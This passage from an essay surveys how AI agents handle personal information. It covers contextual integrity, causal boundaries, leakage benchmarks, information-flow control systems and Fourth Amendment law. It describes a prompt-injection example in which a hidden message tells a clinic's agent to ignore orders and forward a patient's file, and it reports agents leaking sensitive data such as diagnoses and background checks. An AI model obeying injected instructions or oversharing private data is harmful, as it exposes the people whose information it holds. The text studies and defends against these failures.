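1. The clinic wrongs Ana by telling her employer, although nothing crosses her membrane. So a wrong does not require a crossing.
2. A paralysed patient speaks through an implant that reads imagined words from her brain. Information crosses her membrane, but nobody wrongs her. So a crossing is not enough for a wrong.
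3. The border officer wrongs Ana in a country that has long accepted headsets. So a wrong does not require a broken norm.
4. A nurse tells inspectors which surgeon has been injuring patients, although the hospital has always kept such matters to itself. She breaks a norm but wrongs nobody. So a broken norm is not enough for a wrong.

Premise 1 is hard to reject. Anyone who says the clinic broke a promise without violating a boundary must accept that some wrongs involving personal information occur without any boundary crossing.

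A critic of premise 2 could treat the implant as part of the patient and its output as her action, so that nothing crosses without passing through her actions. This makes sense for a willing patient. But if interrogators used the same implant on a prisoner, the critic would have to classify the same signals differently, based on consent rather than causal structure. Critch accepts the premise anyway, since the paramecia in his example exchange DNA without a violation. Surgery is another example.

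Premise 3 is the most disputable. Nissenbaum's definition requires *legitimate* norms, and a norm that lets officers search travellers' minds for political sympathies may not qualify. The officer would then violate Ana's privacy after all. But if a norm counts only when it survives a full ethical evaluation, saying that a flow breaks a norm comes close to saying that it is wrong, and an AI could not use broken norms to discover wrongs. The premise is true if "norm" means a norm that people actually accept, which fits Susser and Cabrera's description of contextual integrity as more an analytical theory than a normative one. The midnight message also supports the premise if the argument covers all wrongs and not only those against privacy.

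Nissenbaum would accept premise 4, since she treats a breach as a reason to investigate. Susser and Cabrera give a less dramatic example, a clinic that replaces its paper forms with an app. Patients' answers now reach a cloud provider and perhaps a software company, which patients don't expect. Whether this is wrong depends on its effects, such as whether patients become less willing to talk openly.

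A test that requires at least one of the two conditions would still miss some wrongs. The generic midnight message wrongs Ana, although it neither breaks a norm of information flow nor crosses her membrane improperly. Requiring both conditions would still count some acts as wrongs when they are not. Suppose a town's custom lets only a husband authorise his wife's treatment, and a doctor there scans an unconscious woman's brain because she had asked for this in writing. The doctor breaks the custom and obtains information that she is not expressing, but she has no grounds for complaint.

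Both conditions can still be useful evidence, just as a fever is useful evidence of an infection even though it is neither necessary nor sufficient for one. The table shows what each conception detects in the five cases.

| Case | Contextual integrity | Critch's boundary | Best defence of the verdict that looks wrong | What the case shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic tells Ana's employer | Breach | No exfiltration | Ana chose to speak, and the clinic's broken promise is a separate wrong | Information can need protection after it has left the person |
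| An officer scans her thoughts | No breach where the practice is customary | High exfiltration | Only legitimate norms count | Custom can permit a serious intrusion |
| An AI infers her depression from public behaviour | Breach by the employer, but not by a friend | No exfiltration | Nobody can forbid others to notice things | Inference can expose a person without a new leak |
| An AI manipulates her with messages | Breach only if it profiles her improperly | No infiltration | Both must leave room for advice and argument | A permitted channel can carry harmful influence |
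| Two AI agents exchange profiles | No norm applies, so evaluate | No exfiltration | A missing norm is not permission | Both tests can lack a verdict when the practice is new |

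## How well current AI systems keep to norms and to barriers

Researchers usually test whether an AI agent respects norms about information by giving it access to someone's email, calendar and files, and a task that ends in a message to someone else. They also write two lists that the agent never sees, one of things the message must include and one of things it must leave out. If Ana's clinic ran such a test, the first list might contain the hours when she is free, and the second her diagnosis. The agent *leaks* if anything on the second list reaches the wrong person. The first list is needed because an agent could avoid leaking by never replying to anyone.

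### How often agents share too much

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built AgentCIScope, a set of 936 office tasks in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack, Google Docs and eight other applications. In one task, a human-resources worker asks an agent to send a hiring manager an update about a job candidate. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, found the candidate's background check while gathering material and included it in the message.

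The researchers tested 12 pairings of a model with an agent framework, the software through which a model uses tools. Every pairing completed at least 93.8% of the tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, running in the company's Claude Code framework, had the lowest leakage rate, at 32.5% of tasks. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 94.4%. Claude Opus 5 leaked more often, in 43.6% of tasks, when it ran in a framework called OpenClaw. When each agent attempted every task five times, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose by 4 to 19 percentage points.

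These rates do not apply to ordinary office work. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked, and they worded the instructions to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) also searched for scenarios in which trial agents completed the task but leaked information. The 15 agents they tested leaked in 67.9% of 117 scenarios on average. Goel and Gurevych advise using the figures only to rank agents.

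The ranking does show, though, that an agent can understand a task very well and still leak information in almost every scenario. Claude Opus 4.7 included everything required in 81.2% of Goel and Gurevych's scenarios and leaked in 13.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything required in 96.6% but leaked in 98.3%.

Small error rates also add up over a series of tasks. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) introduces PrivacyBench, a collection of 986 sequences of four to eight tasks each, with new emails and appointments arriving between tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked nothing in 89.5% of the individual tasks, the best result of six models, but in only 52.9% of the sequences. That is close to the 51% expected if it had the same chance of leaking on each of six tasks (0.895⁶ ≈ 0.51). The weakest model, Kimi K2, got through 13.0% of the sequences without a leak.

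In AgentCIScope, agents leaked credit-card details in 17.1% of the cases where they should have protected them and US Social Security numbers in 29.4%, but booking details in 76.5% and personal preferences in 84.7%. This suggests that they rely heavily on whether a type of information looks sensitive, the habit Nissenbaum warns against. Such an agent might well protect Ana's diagnosis but give away her Thursday appointments, from which her employer could work out the diagnosis.

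Most tests examine only what the agent sends. *AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) also examined the user's instructions, the agent's searches and what the searches returned, in 62 tasks about a fictional user, Emma. When Emma asks her assistant to tell her manager that she is sick, it looks up his address and also receives calendar entries and emails about her fertility treatment. Seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic leaked information in their final messages in 24% to 40% of tasks. A language model acting as judge found an improper flow of information at some stage in 82% to 94% of tasks.

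The higher range is weaker evidence about the agents than it seems, because many of the violations were in Emma's instructions, which the researchers wrote, and many others arose because a calendar or email tool returned more than the task needed. The count also depends on how violations are detected. For GPT-5, a keyword search found violations in 53% of tasks and the judging model found them in 82%. Still, an assistant that has read about the fertility treatment can mention it later, and withholding the emails would prevent this.

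### Refusing the right person

Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, score wrongful withholding the same way as wrongful sharing. They had two language models play characters who chat online. One character holds a private item, such as a bank account number, and the other tries to get it. They varied whether the activity required the item and whether the person asking was entitled to it. For example, when a student is due a refund for an online course, the billing office needs her bank details. She should give them to the billing officer who asks, but not to a fellow student.

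With Gemini 2.5 Flash in the basic set-up, the character shared the item every time the right person needed it, and never when the activity didn't require it and the asker had no relevant role. The mistakes came in the cases between these two. Characters leaked most readily when the need was real but the wrong person asked, and all four models tested did this. In the refund scenario, the character gave the fellow student her account number under all three wordings of the office's requirement. The employer's agent plans shifts and doesn't need Ana's medical certificate, though the payroll office may. The agent could exploit the same weakness by telling the clinic, truthfully, that Ana's sick pay depends on the certificate.

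Characters given memories that made them trusting handed over information that the activity didn't call for. Sceptical ones were more careful but sometimes refused people who were entitled to an answer. An abstract of *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* for the machine-learning conference ICML says that protection and usefulness traded off in every variant. The full text is more cautious and notes that activities and roles differ between the groups of scenarios, so no single feature explains the differences. Goel and Gurevych also have evidence against a fixed trade-off. Among agents that attempted the task, three simple interventions reduced leakage by 33 to 36 points, and the agents also included more of the required information.

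The chat experiments also call for caution because a model playing a gullible farmer is supposed to write what a gullible farmer would write, so a leak doesn't necessarily show that the model would make the same mistake as an assistant. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to role-play at all, even when a university worker legitimately needed a student's bank details to pay a stipend. The researchers report this separately because refusing to play a role is different from withholding information.

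### Training and planning

Developers can try to improve an agent's judgement by training it. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, used about 700 examples written by GPT-4, each a task with a mixture of required and restricted information. The model first reasons about which items are appropriate to share and then writes its answer. The training algorithm samples several answers to the same task and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. An answer in the wrong format scores −1, and any other answer scores

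R = (share of required items included) − (share of restricted items included).

Suppose the clinic's agent has to send Ana's employer her name and free hours, and must not send her diagnosis or medication. A perfect reply scores 1, and one that also contains the diagnosis scores 0.5. Sending all four items and sending nothing both score 0, so this reward does not favor silence over telling the employer everything. With ten restricted items instead of two, revealing the diagnosis would lower the score by only 0.1. The scoring also relies on keywords, so a reply that Ana "has been struggling with her mood" might go unpenalized.

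The training worked quite well despite this crude reward. On held-out examples, the share of answers that included all the required information and none of the restricted information rose from 24.5% to 73.4% for Mistral 7B, a small open model. For Qwen2.5 14B, the largest model tested, it rose only from 37.5% to 50.0%.

The improvement partly carried over to PrivacyLens, an older benchmark with human annotations. According to Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI*, training reduced Qwen2.5 14B's leakage from 52.9% to 33.9%, while its helpfulness score barely changed, from 2.37 to 2.30 out of 3. Llama 3.1 8B's leakage went from 18.2% to 18.5%. These results show that such training can help, but the trained models are small and old by now, so the results don't show how much it would help a current model.

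Staab and colleagues make the model plan what it will share, without changing the model itself. Their system, PrivacyFlow, has the model list every piece of information it intends to share, with its source, original purpose and recipients. The model then works out what each recipient could infer by combining the new information with what they already know. It checks the flows for problems, then carries out the plan, revises it, blocks it or asks the user. The inference step addresses cases like Ana's calendar. In one failure they describe, the agent replaced the details of an illness with "medical hardship", but the recipient was a hospital that could look up the patient's records.

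PrivacyFlow reduced the number of tasks with leaks by 53% to 80%, depending on the model. Telling the model to protect privacy did very little to reduce leaks, and with Gemini 3.8 Flash it increased them. PrivacyFlow's planning also lowered DeepSeek V3.2's average task-completion score from 0.90 to 0.72 and made Gemini 3.8 Flash take almost four times as long.

If an approved request counts as a success, asking the user raises the share of sequences in which GPT-5.4 avoided leaks and did a reasonable job from 69.9% to 98.2%. This result is weaker than it looks because the "user" was another model that approved almost anything, and GPT-5.4 asked for approval in 89.4% of tasks. A doctor with thirty patients to see would either ignore that many requests or stop using the agent.

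### Who decided what was appropriate

All of these results depend on the two lists. The table shows who drew them up, and which of Nissenbaum's five parameters they specify.

| Study | Who decided what was appropriate | Parameters specified |
|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues | GPT-4, given a principle such as confidentiality or consent | All five |
| Ngong and colleagues | The researchers, drawing on US regulations and social contexts | All five |
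| Goel and Gurevych | Language models that varied 28 scenarios written by hand; the researchers checked a sample | Recipient and information; the task implies the rest |
| Ebead and colleagues | The researchers' scheme of need and entitlement; Gemini models wrote and checked the scenarios | All five |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-5.4, using a fixed list of 39 types of information, three simulated attitudes to privacy and the texts of privacy laws | All but the transmission principle |
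| Staab and colleagues | Gemini models, which listed who may know each sensitive fact | Information and permitted recipients |

Yan Shvartzshnaider, who wrote the glossary of contextual integrity with Nissenbaum, thinks such tests misapply the theory. In *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) checked nine earlier works for four features of a faithful application: treating privacy as appropriate flow rather than secrecy, judging flows by the norms of a social context, stating all five parameters, and evaluating whether the norms are legitimate. Seven works stated all five parameters, but only one treated privacy as appropriate flow. None used real norms or evaluated their legitimacy.

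The nine works used substitutes for norms, such as laws or survey answers. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu point out that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate her privacy. Preferences are also a poor substitute, since some patients would object to the reporting of infectious diseases.

The later tests only partly answer this criticism. Three of the six state all five parameters. Ebead and colleagues come closest to treating privacy as appropriate flow, because their scoring treats a character's refusal to give information to the billing office as the same sort of mistake as telling a stranger. But none of the six establishes what norms people in a given sphere actually hold. Guo and colleagues combine two of the substitutes that Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reject, and they simulate their survey respondents. The same model, given different instructions, plays a privacy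 enthusiast, a moderate and someone unconcerned about privacy. Guo and colleagues protect an item only if all three object to sharing it, which is a less demanding standard than it would be with three real people.

None of the six decides its labels by evaluating the purposes of the context. PrivacyFlow does something similar by weighing possible harm to people against the usefulness of sharing, but it considers usefulness to the task, not to health care or education as a whole.

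Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also criticize researchers for rarely checking whether rewording a question changes a model's answer. The five runs in AgentCIScope and the three wordings of the refund scenario begin to address this.

The criticism matters more in some cases than in others. In a pilot study by Staab and colleagues, an agent scheduling a meeting to dismiss an employee told that employee about a covert investigation. No sensible account of workplace norms would permit this. The 84.7% leakage rate for personal preferences is more doubtful, because it may include remarks that nobody would mind. The tests also can't show whether an agent would recognise a bad norm. In the imagined town where employers phone the company doctor for diagnoses, an agent that disclosed them would get a perfect score if the test's lists were based on local custom.

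### A barrier that tracks labels

A barrier doesn't depend on the agent's judgement in the same way. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system designed mainly to stop *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. The employer's agent might add a line to its message telling the clinic's agent to ignore its orders and forward Ana's file. FIDES would handle the message as follows.

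1. Tools attach labels to data. One label lists who may read the data, and another marks the data as trusted or untrusted. Say that Ana's record has the readers {Ana, doctor}, and her appointment calendar has the readers {Ana, doctor, employer}. The employer's message is untrusted.
2. The system combines labels whenever it combines data. Only people who may read every source may read the result, so a reply based on both the record and the calendar has the readers {Ana, doctor}. A result with any untrusted source is untrusted.
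3. The system can hide data from the model that plans the agent's actions. It stores the employer's message in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the message on to a tool without reading it.
4. If the planning model needs to know something about the hidden text, it can put a question to a second model that has no access to tools. The designers can restrict the reply to a yes or no, which leaves little room for hidden instructions.
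5. Before each action, ordinary software compares the labels with a policy. It can refuse to send data to anyone who isn't among the readers, and refuse any important action that untrusted text may have influenced.

Step 5 would stop the clinic's agent from sending the employer anything derived from Ana's record, however persuasive the message was. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 everyday tasks and a set of prompt-injection attacks. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o. With the checks, no attack succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when there were no attacks.

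| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Enforcing security greatly reduced the number of tasks completed, although hiding data in variables recovered some of the loss in every area except travel. Better models should reduce the loss. With OpenAI's o1 in place of GPT-4o, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Some of the loss is deliberate, however, because many banking tasks require the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, and a policy that allowed this would also allow attacks.

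The barrier is only as good as its labels, and somebody has to decide that the employer isn't among the readers of Ana's record. For the emails in AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues suggest counting the sender and recipients as readers. This rule is reasonable for emails, but it is itself a much simplified norm. A list of readers can't express that a doctor may discuss Ana with a colleague for a second opinion but not at a dinner party. Staab and colleagues note that their lists of who may know each fact resemble these labels, so their test has the same limitation.

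Restricting a reply to yes or no also protects secrets less well than it protects against hidden instructions. One bit is enough to reveal whether Ana is depressed, so a policy that released every one-bit answer as harmless would release her diagnosis.

### A model that judges and a barrier that withholds

In 2024, Eugene Bagdasarian and colleagues proposed AirGapAgent, a system that combines the two approaches. A model first judges which of the user's data a task requires, and the agent that talks to outsiders receives only those data. At the clinic, one model would read Ana's file and the request about shifts, then pass on her free hours. The agent that answered the employer would never have seen the diagnosis, so it could not be tricked into revealing it.

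The protection is strong against clever questions but doesn't correct a mistake in the first step. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also object to the standard used by AirGapAgent's first model, which treats data as private when the task doesn't need them. Whether a task needs data doesn't determine whether using them is appropriate. The clinic doesn't need to wish Ana a happy birthday, but there is nothing wrong with doing so. An insurer's agent might need her therapy notes to finish a risk assessment that it should not be making.

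In a current design from Microsoft, software enforces the barrier and the model plans around it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes PRUDENTIA, which is built on FIDES. In FIDES, the planning model isn't given the policies, so it attempts actions that the software then blocks. PRUDENTIA gives the model each tool's policy and the label of its current conversation. Before reading untrusted text, the model has to explain why it needs to and what it will do next.

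PRUDENTIA can also ask a person to vouch for a text. If an email lists ten chores, the agent can do all ten once the user approves the email, instead of asking ten times. This saves time, but one careless approval can allow all ten actions. On AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help and reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would grant the approvals needed for the tasks the agent completed.

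PRUDENTIA does not let the agent ask for a general release of secret data. Kolluri and colleagues considered allowing this but decided against it, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends so much on the situation that a person should approve each one. If Ana asked the clinic to explain her condition to her employer, a member of staff could approve that message without unlocking her record for later ones.

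The policy they use allows the agent to send data if the recipients are permitted readers *or* if no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it. Suppose Ana's doctor tells the agent to update her employer, and the agent includes her diagnosis, which the employer isn't permitted to read. No untrusted text influenced the decision, so the policy lets the message through. Most of the leaks in the tests of norms were of this kind, with a well-meaning user and no attacker. A clinic could close this gap by requiring both conditions, as Costa and colleagues also describe, but it would then need more approvals.

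PrivacyFlow has the opposite weakness. Its planning model judges appropriateness in some detail and lists the approved information, but no software forces the agent to keep to the list. Enforcing the list with labels might bring only a small improvement. Staab and colleagues traced 200 failures of PrivacyFlow with Gemini 3.8 Flash and found that 90% began when the model first assessed the request or drew up its plan. In those cases, a barrier would have enforced the wrong list. Enforcement could have prevented at most the other 10%, although it would matter more if someone were trying to mislead the agent.

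### Software barriers and Markov blankets

A software barrier differs from a person's Markov blanket. FIDES restricts the movement of files and messages, nearly all of which are already outside Ana. Its labels record where data came from and who may read it, but they don't establish that anything is statistically independent of anything else. Even a perfect barrier around the clinic's records wouldn't stop a wristband from reading Ana's pulse every night.

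The nearest equivalent in computer security is *non-interference*, which requires that secret data not affect anything an outsider can observe. Costa and colleagues decided against it because an agent that had read secret data could then use almost no tools with publicly visible effects. FIDES guarantees a weaker property, *explicit secrecy*, which covers the direct copying of data but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. Suppose the clinic's agent opens a public web page about crisis lines only when a patient's record mentions depression. It sends nothing from the record, but anyone who can see which pages it opens learns something about the patient.

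None of these studies measures infiltration or exfiltration as Critch defines them, and the work on finding boundaries in data has mostly used equations and simulations. Measuring exfiltration from a real person would be much harder than counting leaks, because Critch's formula holds her actions, her perceptions and the rest of the world fixed. Even if thirty yes-or-no features described all of these, there would be more than a billion combinations, and an observer would hardly ever see the same one twice, so a usable estimate would need strong assumptions about which features matter.

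Leakage rates can't replace the missing measurements either, because almost every leak in these tests starts from an email, a calendar or a file and so involves no exfiltration.

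## Existing ways of combining causal boundaries with social norms

Systems such as AirGapAgent and PRUDENTIA combine a model's judgement with a software barrier, but neither the judgement nor the barrier measures a person's causal boundary. Privacy scholars, philosophers, safety researchers and judges have each combined causal facts with social norms in other ways. They differ over what role the facts should play and what role the norms should play.

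### Causal models describe the flow and norms judge it

Sebastian Benthall keeps Nissenbaum's idea that norms determine whether a flow is proper, but he thinks her theory needs a better account of what flows. What a recipient can learn from a message depends on how the message came about and on what else she knows, though people talk as if the information were inside the message.

Benthall illustrates this with a school test. Alice, a teacher, ranks her students without ties and tells each of them privately where they came. She tells Bob that he is second and Eve that she is first. Eve's message doesn't mention Bob, but Eve knows how Alice's system works, so she can infer that Alice told Bob he was second at best. Did information about Bob flow to Eve? The causal network is very simple:

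Bob's message ← ranking → Eve's message

Neither message influences the other. If Alice had sent Bob the wrong rank, Eve's message would have been the same. But the two have a common cause, so each is evidence about the other. Following the philosopher Fred Dretske, Benthall calls such lawlike connections *nomic associations*. He defines a *situated information flow* as a causal flow that has nomic associations because of its place in a larger causal structure. He thinks the ordinary phrase "information flow" can mean either the causal flow or the associations.

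How much Eve learns about Bob depends on the size of the class. If there are *n* students and every ranking is equally likely, the two messages share log₂ *n* − log₂ (*n* − 1) bits of information. That is one bit in a class of two, where Eve's rank determines Bob's, and 0.07 bits in a class of twenty, even though Alice's words to Eve are the same.

Similarly, Ana's calendar entry "Busy on Thursdays at four" reveals very little to a stranger, but it reveals her diagnosis to an employer who knows that the clinic runs only a depression group at that hour. Benthall concludes in *Situated Information Flow Theory* that rules about a category of information, such as health data, have to specify a class of observers and what those observers can reasonably be expected to know already. He also argues that restrictions on transfers of data are more precise and easier to enforce than restrictions on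 information flow. The clinic can check whether its agent sent the calendar, but it can hardly check everything the employer already knew. Companies that aggregate data have a further advantage because they learn the causal structure from the data, so Ana's employer may understand better than she does what her calendar reveals.

This approach handles the clinic's disclosure better than Critch's measure, which detects no leak. A network with separate variables for the clinic and the employer can show what the employer learned, but not whether the employer should have learned it. Eve's inference about Bob looks harmless, and the network has the same form as one in which two patients receive results from the same genetic test.

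Benthall and Sivan-Sevilla, in *Regulatory CI*, supply the missing judgement. They propose that privacy regulators model each situation as a causal game, and they define a context by its purposes, its roles, the ends of the people in each role, the kinds of information involved and the norms. The regulators would then proceed in steps:

1. They state the purpose of the context. An election, for example, exists to choose representatives legitimately.
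2. They draw a network of variables in which some nodes are decisions and others are payoffs. Arrows into a decision show what the person knows when making it.
3. They work out the equilibrium under the proposed norms, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own decisions.
4. They count the norms as legitimate if the equilibrium outcomes achieve the purpose.

After that, the regulators monitor whether real flows follow the norms and whether the outcomes match the model's predictions.

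Their example is the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The consultancy collected data on 87 million Facebook users without their consent, through an app that gathered information about survey respondents and their friends. Political campaigns used the resulting personality profiles to target advertisements in 2016. In the model, a user's personality affects both what she does on Facebook and how she reacts to advertisements. If advertisers can see her activity, they can pick the advertisement most likely to work on someone like her, so her best decision about how to use Facebook depends on their decision. Game theorists call this *strategic reliance*. She can decide without considering advertisers if they can't see her activity. The Facebook users didn't know about the flow of data, so they couldn't take it into account. Benthall and Sivan-Sevilla imagine a committee of regulators that measures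 voters' autonomy by the absence of this kind of manipulation.

A hidden flow could harm Ana more than she gains from the habit that creates it. Suppose the convenience of answering messages late at night is worth 1 to her and a bad contract is worth -10. Her late replies reveal when she is anxious. If the employer's agent uses them to time its offer, her chance of signing rises from 10% to 40%, which increases her expected loss by 3. She keeps answering at night only because she doesn't know this. Nissenbaum's five parameters don't describe the offer's effect on Ana, whereas the causal game includes it in her payoff.

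Regulators can also use the model to look for signs of hidden information flows. In the imagined case, they notice that some advertisers earn much more from groups that use social media heavily. Under the approved norms, advertisers' earnings from a group should be independent of its social media use, so the correlation suggests a hidden flow and the regulators investigate.

However, the arrows alone can't distinguish exploitation from care. Ana's illness affects both what she tells her doctor and how she responds to treatment, and the doctor chooses the treatment after hearing what she says. The Cambridge Analytica diagram has the same pattern. The doctor differs from the advertiser only in the payoffs and the purpose of the context, so the model's result depends heavily on who specifies them. A border agency that listed only security as its purpose might well approve the brain-reading headset,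 since nothing in the model specially protects the inside of a person's head. Benthall and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that consensus about purposes is hard to achieve and that their diagrams are unrealistically simple.

Benthall and Sivan-Sevilla define legitimacy only in terms of equilibrium outcomes, and an equilibrium normally assumes that the players know what game they are playing. The scandal depended on users who didn't. The paper draws separate diagrams for the user's and the advertiser's points of view, but the definition doesn't refer to them. Their committee also permits general political advertising that uses no personal profile. Similarly, the regulators would not catch a false midnight deadline that the employer sends to all its staff, because it involves no hidden flow.

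### Convention chooses the boundary

Regulatory CI uses causal models but has no boundary around the person. Two philosophers suggest how a society could keep such a boundary while letting convention decide where it lies.

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *The Right to Privacy* (1975) that the right to privacy is a cluster of rights that all belong to other families too, mainly rights over property and over one's own person, so people don't need a separate right to privacy to explain their complaints. In her best-known example, a man keeps a picture in a wall safe, and a neighbour looks at it through the wall with an X-ray device. According to Thomson, the neighbour wrongs him because owning a picture includes a right that others not look at it. Someone who uses an amplifier to overhear a couple arguing quietly at home violates their rights over their persons, which include a right not to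 be listened to.

In *Thomson on Privacy* (1975), T. M. Scanlon agreed with Thomson that there is no single overarching right to privacy, but he thought the rights in the cluster were all based on people's interest in having some zone where they needn't be alert for others watching or listening. Convention sets the edges of the zone, and ownership matters because conventions often use it to mark them. If the man had borrowed the picture from a friend, he would have much the same complaint about the neighbour, which supports Scanlon's view.

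It may not matter much which of several lines a society adopts by convention, as long as people know where the line is and can relax behind it. Once the society has adopted one, though, crossing it is a moral matter, because it harms an interest that isn't merely conventional.

This fits the fixed-membrane conception well. Several boundaries for Ana were consistent with the causal structure: her skin, her skin and phone, or her household. Convention could determine which one to use, and Critch's formulas could then measure leaks through it. If people in Ana's town treat phones as private, her employer can't justify taking an unsent note from her phone by claiming that her boundary is her skin.

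The reader of *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* who raised property and municipal boundaries saw a practical benefit in choosing boundaries this way, since developers could build AI systems that enforce the boundaries the law already protects without first deriving them objectively. The reader also gave harder cases in which a choice seems unavoidable, such as deciding when a fetus or baby gets a boundary of its own.

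The interest Scanlon describes also provides a standard for criticising conventions. If officials could read people's thoughts anywhere at any time, nobody would have a zone, however well established the practice was. The standard applies to inference too. If the employer's agent can diagnose depression from Ana's pace in the lobby, she has to watch how she walks, which is a burden even though exfiltration is zero.

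But an interest in having *some* zone doesn't determine how large it should be. Travellers who submit to a headset for ten minutes at the border can still think freely at home. A government could argue that this is enough, and refuting that would require adding a premise about the importance of thoughts to Scanlon's argument. An interest in being unobserved also doesn't cover manipulation by someone who observes nothing. And conventions take time to form, so the two AI agents could exchange profiles of Ana for months before people agreed on whether the profiles fell within her zone.

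### The boundary is the default and permission lifts it

A society doesn't have to decide in advance whether to allow each boundary crossing if the person inside the boundary can decide for herself. In Dalrymple's surgeon example, the patient's boundary stays at her skin, but she allows only the surgeon to cross it, and only to operate.

In the same dialogue, Dalrymple says his ultimate goal is to formalise injunctions against doing harm, against disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, against excluding humans from cooperation. He takes these three from the philosopher Garrett Cullity. A boundary without permissions helps with the first injunction but violates the second, because it overrides the patient's choice. For the third, he imagines an AI using boundaries to identify the humans in a world. The AI would then treat them as players in a cooperative game, even if it could model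 their internal workings well enough to see them more like background characters in a video game.

This explains why Critch's "boundary protocols" appeal to Dalrymple. In Lakin's summary, an AI would find the protocol and follow it, which would make its cooperation with other agents safe. Dalrymple thinks the full version would be "strictly superior" to his own use of boundaries if it worked out. The mathematics was still missing at the time of the dialogue, and he hoped Critch could give some indication of it at a forthcoming workshop.

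A crude protocol is easy to state:

> A crossing is allowed only if the person gave a permission that covers it beforehand and has not withdrawn it since.

The temporal logic of Barth and colleagues can already express rules of roughly this form for messages. For physical crossings, "beforehand" is harder to define. Critch's formalism uses a single clock for the whole world, which Dalrymple calls clearly inadequate. He would rather record only which events come causally before which others. That seems right for consent, since a surgeon must cut *because* the patient agreed, not just after she agreed, and must stop if she changes her mind.

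It is much harder to define what a permission covers and when it counts. If the surgeon finds a second tumour during the operation, he has to decide whether the patient's consent extends to it. An unconscious stranger brought in by ambulance has given no permission, so a surgeon following the crude protocol would let her die. Hospitals handle such cases through social norms about consent forms, next of kin and emergencies. Ana's midnight signature is a permission too, and a protocol that accepted every signature would reward whoever was best at extracting them. Critch's decision rule doesn't help here, because it can describe her giving in as accurately as her choosing freely.

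Experience with personal data suggests that these are not rare exceptions. Benthall and Sivan-Sevilla point out that Facebook relied on notice and consent before the Cambridge Analytica scandal. It told users only part of what it did with their data, and they could not have anticipated what others would infer from it. The survey app in the scandal also collected data about the friends of people who took the survey, so one person's click exposed many others. Consent to surgery rarely affects other people in this way, but information often concerns several people at once. If Ana agrees to share her family's medical history, she also shares her mother's.

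Permission also has no effect when nothing crosses the boundary. The clinic's reply to the employer doesn't cross Ana's skin, so a protocol that guards only her skin doesn't require her consent for it.

### Either test is enough

US judges have spent about a century working out when the police need permission to gather information. The Fourth Amendment protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches by the government, so it doesn't bind a private employer such as Ana's. A court first decides whether the police conducted a search, and then whether the search was reasonable, which usually requires a warrant from a magistrate. This resembles the distinction between a crossing and a violation, since a reasonable search wrongs nobody.

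Justice Elena Kagan retold much of this history in the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the latest major case. The table shows how the test for a search has changed.

| Case | What the police did | Was it a search? | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmstead* (1928) | Tapped telephone lines without entering the suspects' property | No | No physical intrusion |
| *Katz* (1967) | Recorded a man's calls from outside a telephone booth | Yes | His expectation of privacy |
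| *Kyllo* (2001) | Measured the heat coming from a house | Yes | Privacy of the home, however trivial the detail |
| *Jones* (2012) | Attached a GPS tracker to a car | Yes | Trespass, with five justices also finding a breach of expectations |
| *Carpenter* (2018) | Obtained seven days of a phone's location records | Yes | Expectation of privacy |
| *Chatrie* (2026) | Obtained two hours of a phone's location records | Yes | Expectation of privacy, with one justice relying on property |

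The early test uses a kind of fixed boundary, though one based on property law rather than causal structure. Such a boundary can miss intrusions like the wiretap in *Olmstead*, where the suspects' words had left their homes through the telephone wires, so the police could listen without entering. Critch's measure would give the same result, because speech is an action and a wiretap picks up only what a speaker has already let out. Justice Brandeis argued in dissent that the Amendment covered every unjustified intrusion on privacy, whatever the means.

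The Court later adopted this view in *Katz*. A search now occurs when the government intrudes on something a person seeks to keep private, if society is prepared to recognise the expectation of privacy as reasonable. This test is context-relative because a person may reasonably expect privacy in a closed telephone booth but not when shouting across a street.

*Kyllo* restored a firmer line at the house. The government argued that its thermal imager detected only heat that had already reached the outside of the walls. The Court replied that even an officer who barely opens the front door and sees nothing but a rug has conducted a search. This rule doesn't depend on how much the officer learns, whereas Zarncke's method for finding agents tolerates small leaks. But the Court limited its holding to devices "not in general public use", so the line could move if thermal imagers became common.

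In *Jones*, five justices held that the police had conducted a search by trespassing on the car. An overlapping group of five thought that tracking it for so long breached the driver's reasonable expectations, even though he drove in public. Either ground can therefore be enough. Trespassing on a person's property can count as a search even if nobody expects privacy there any longer, and so can surveillance that breaches her reasonable expectations without the police touching anything.

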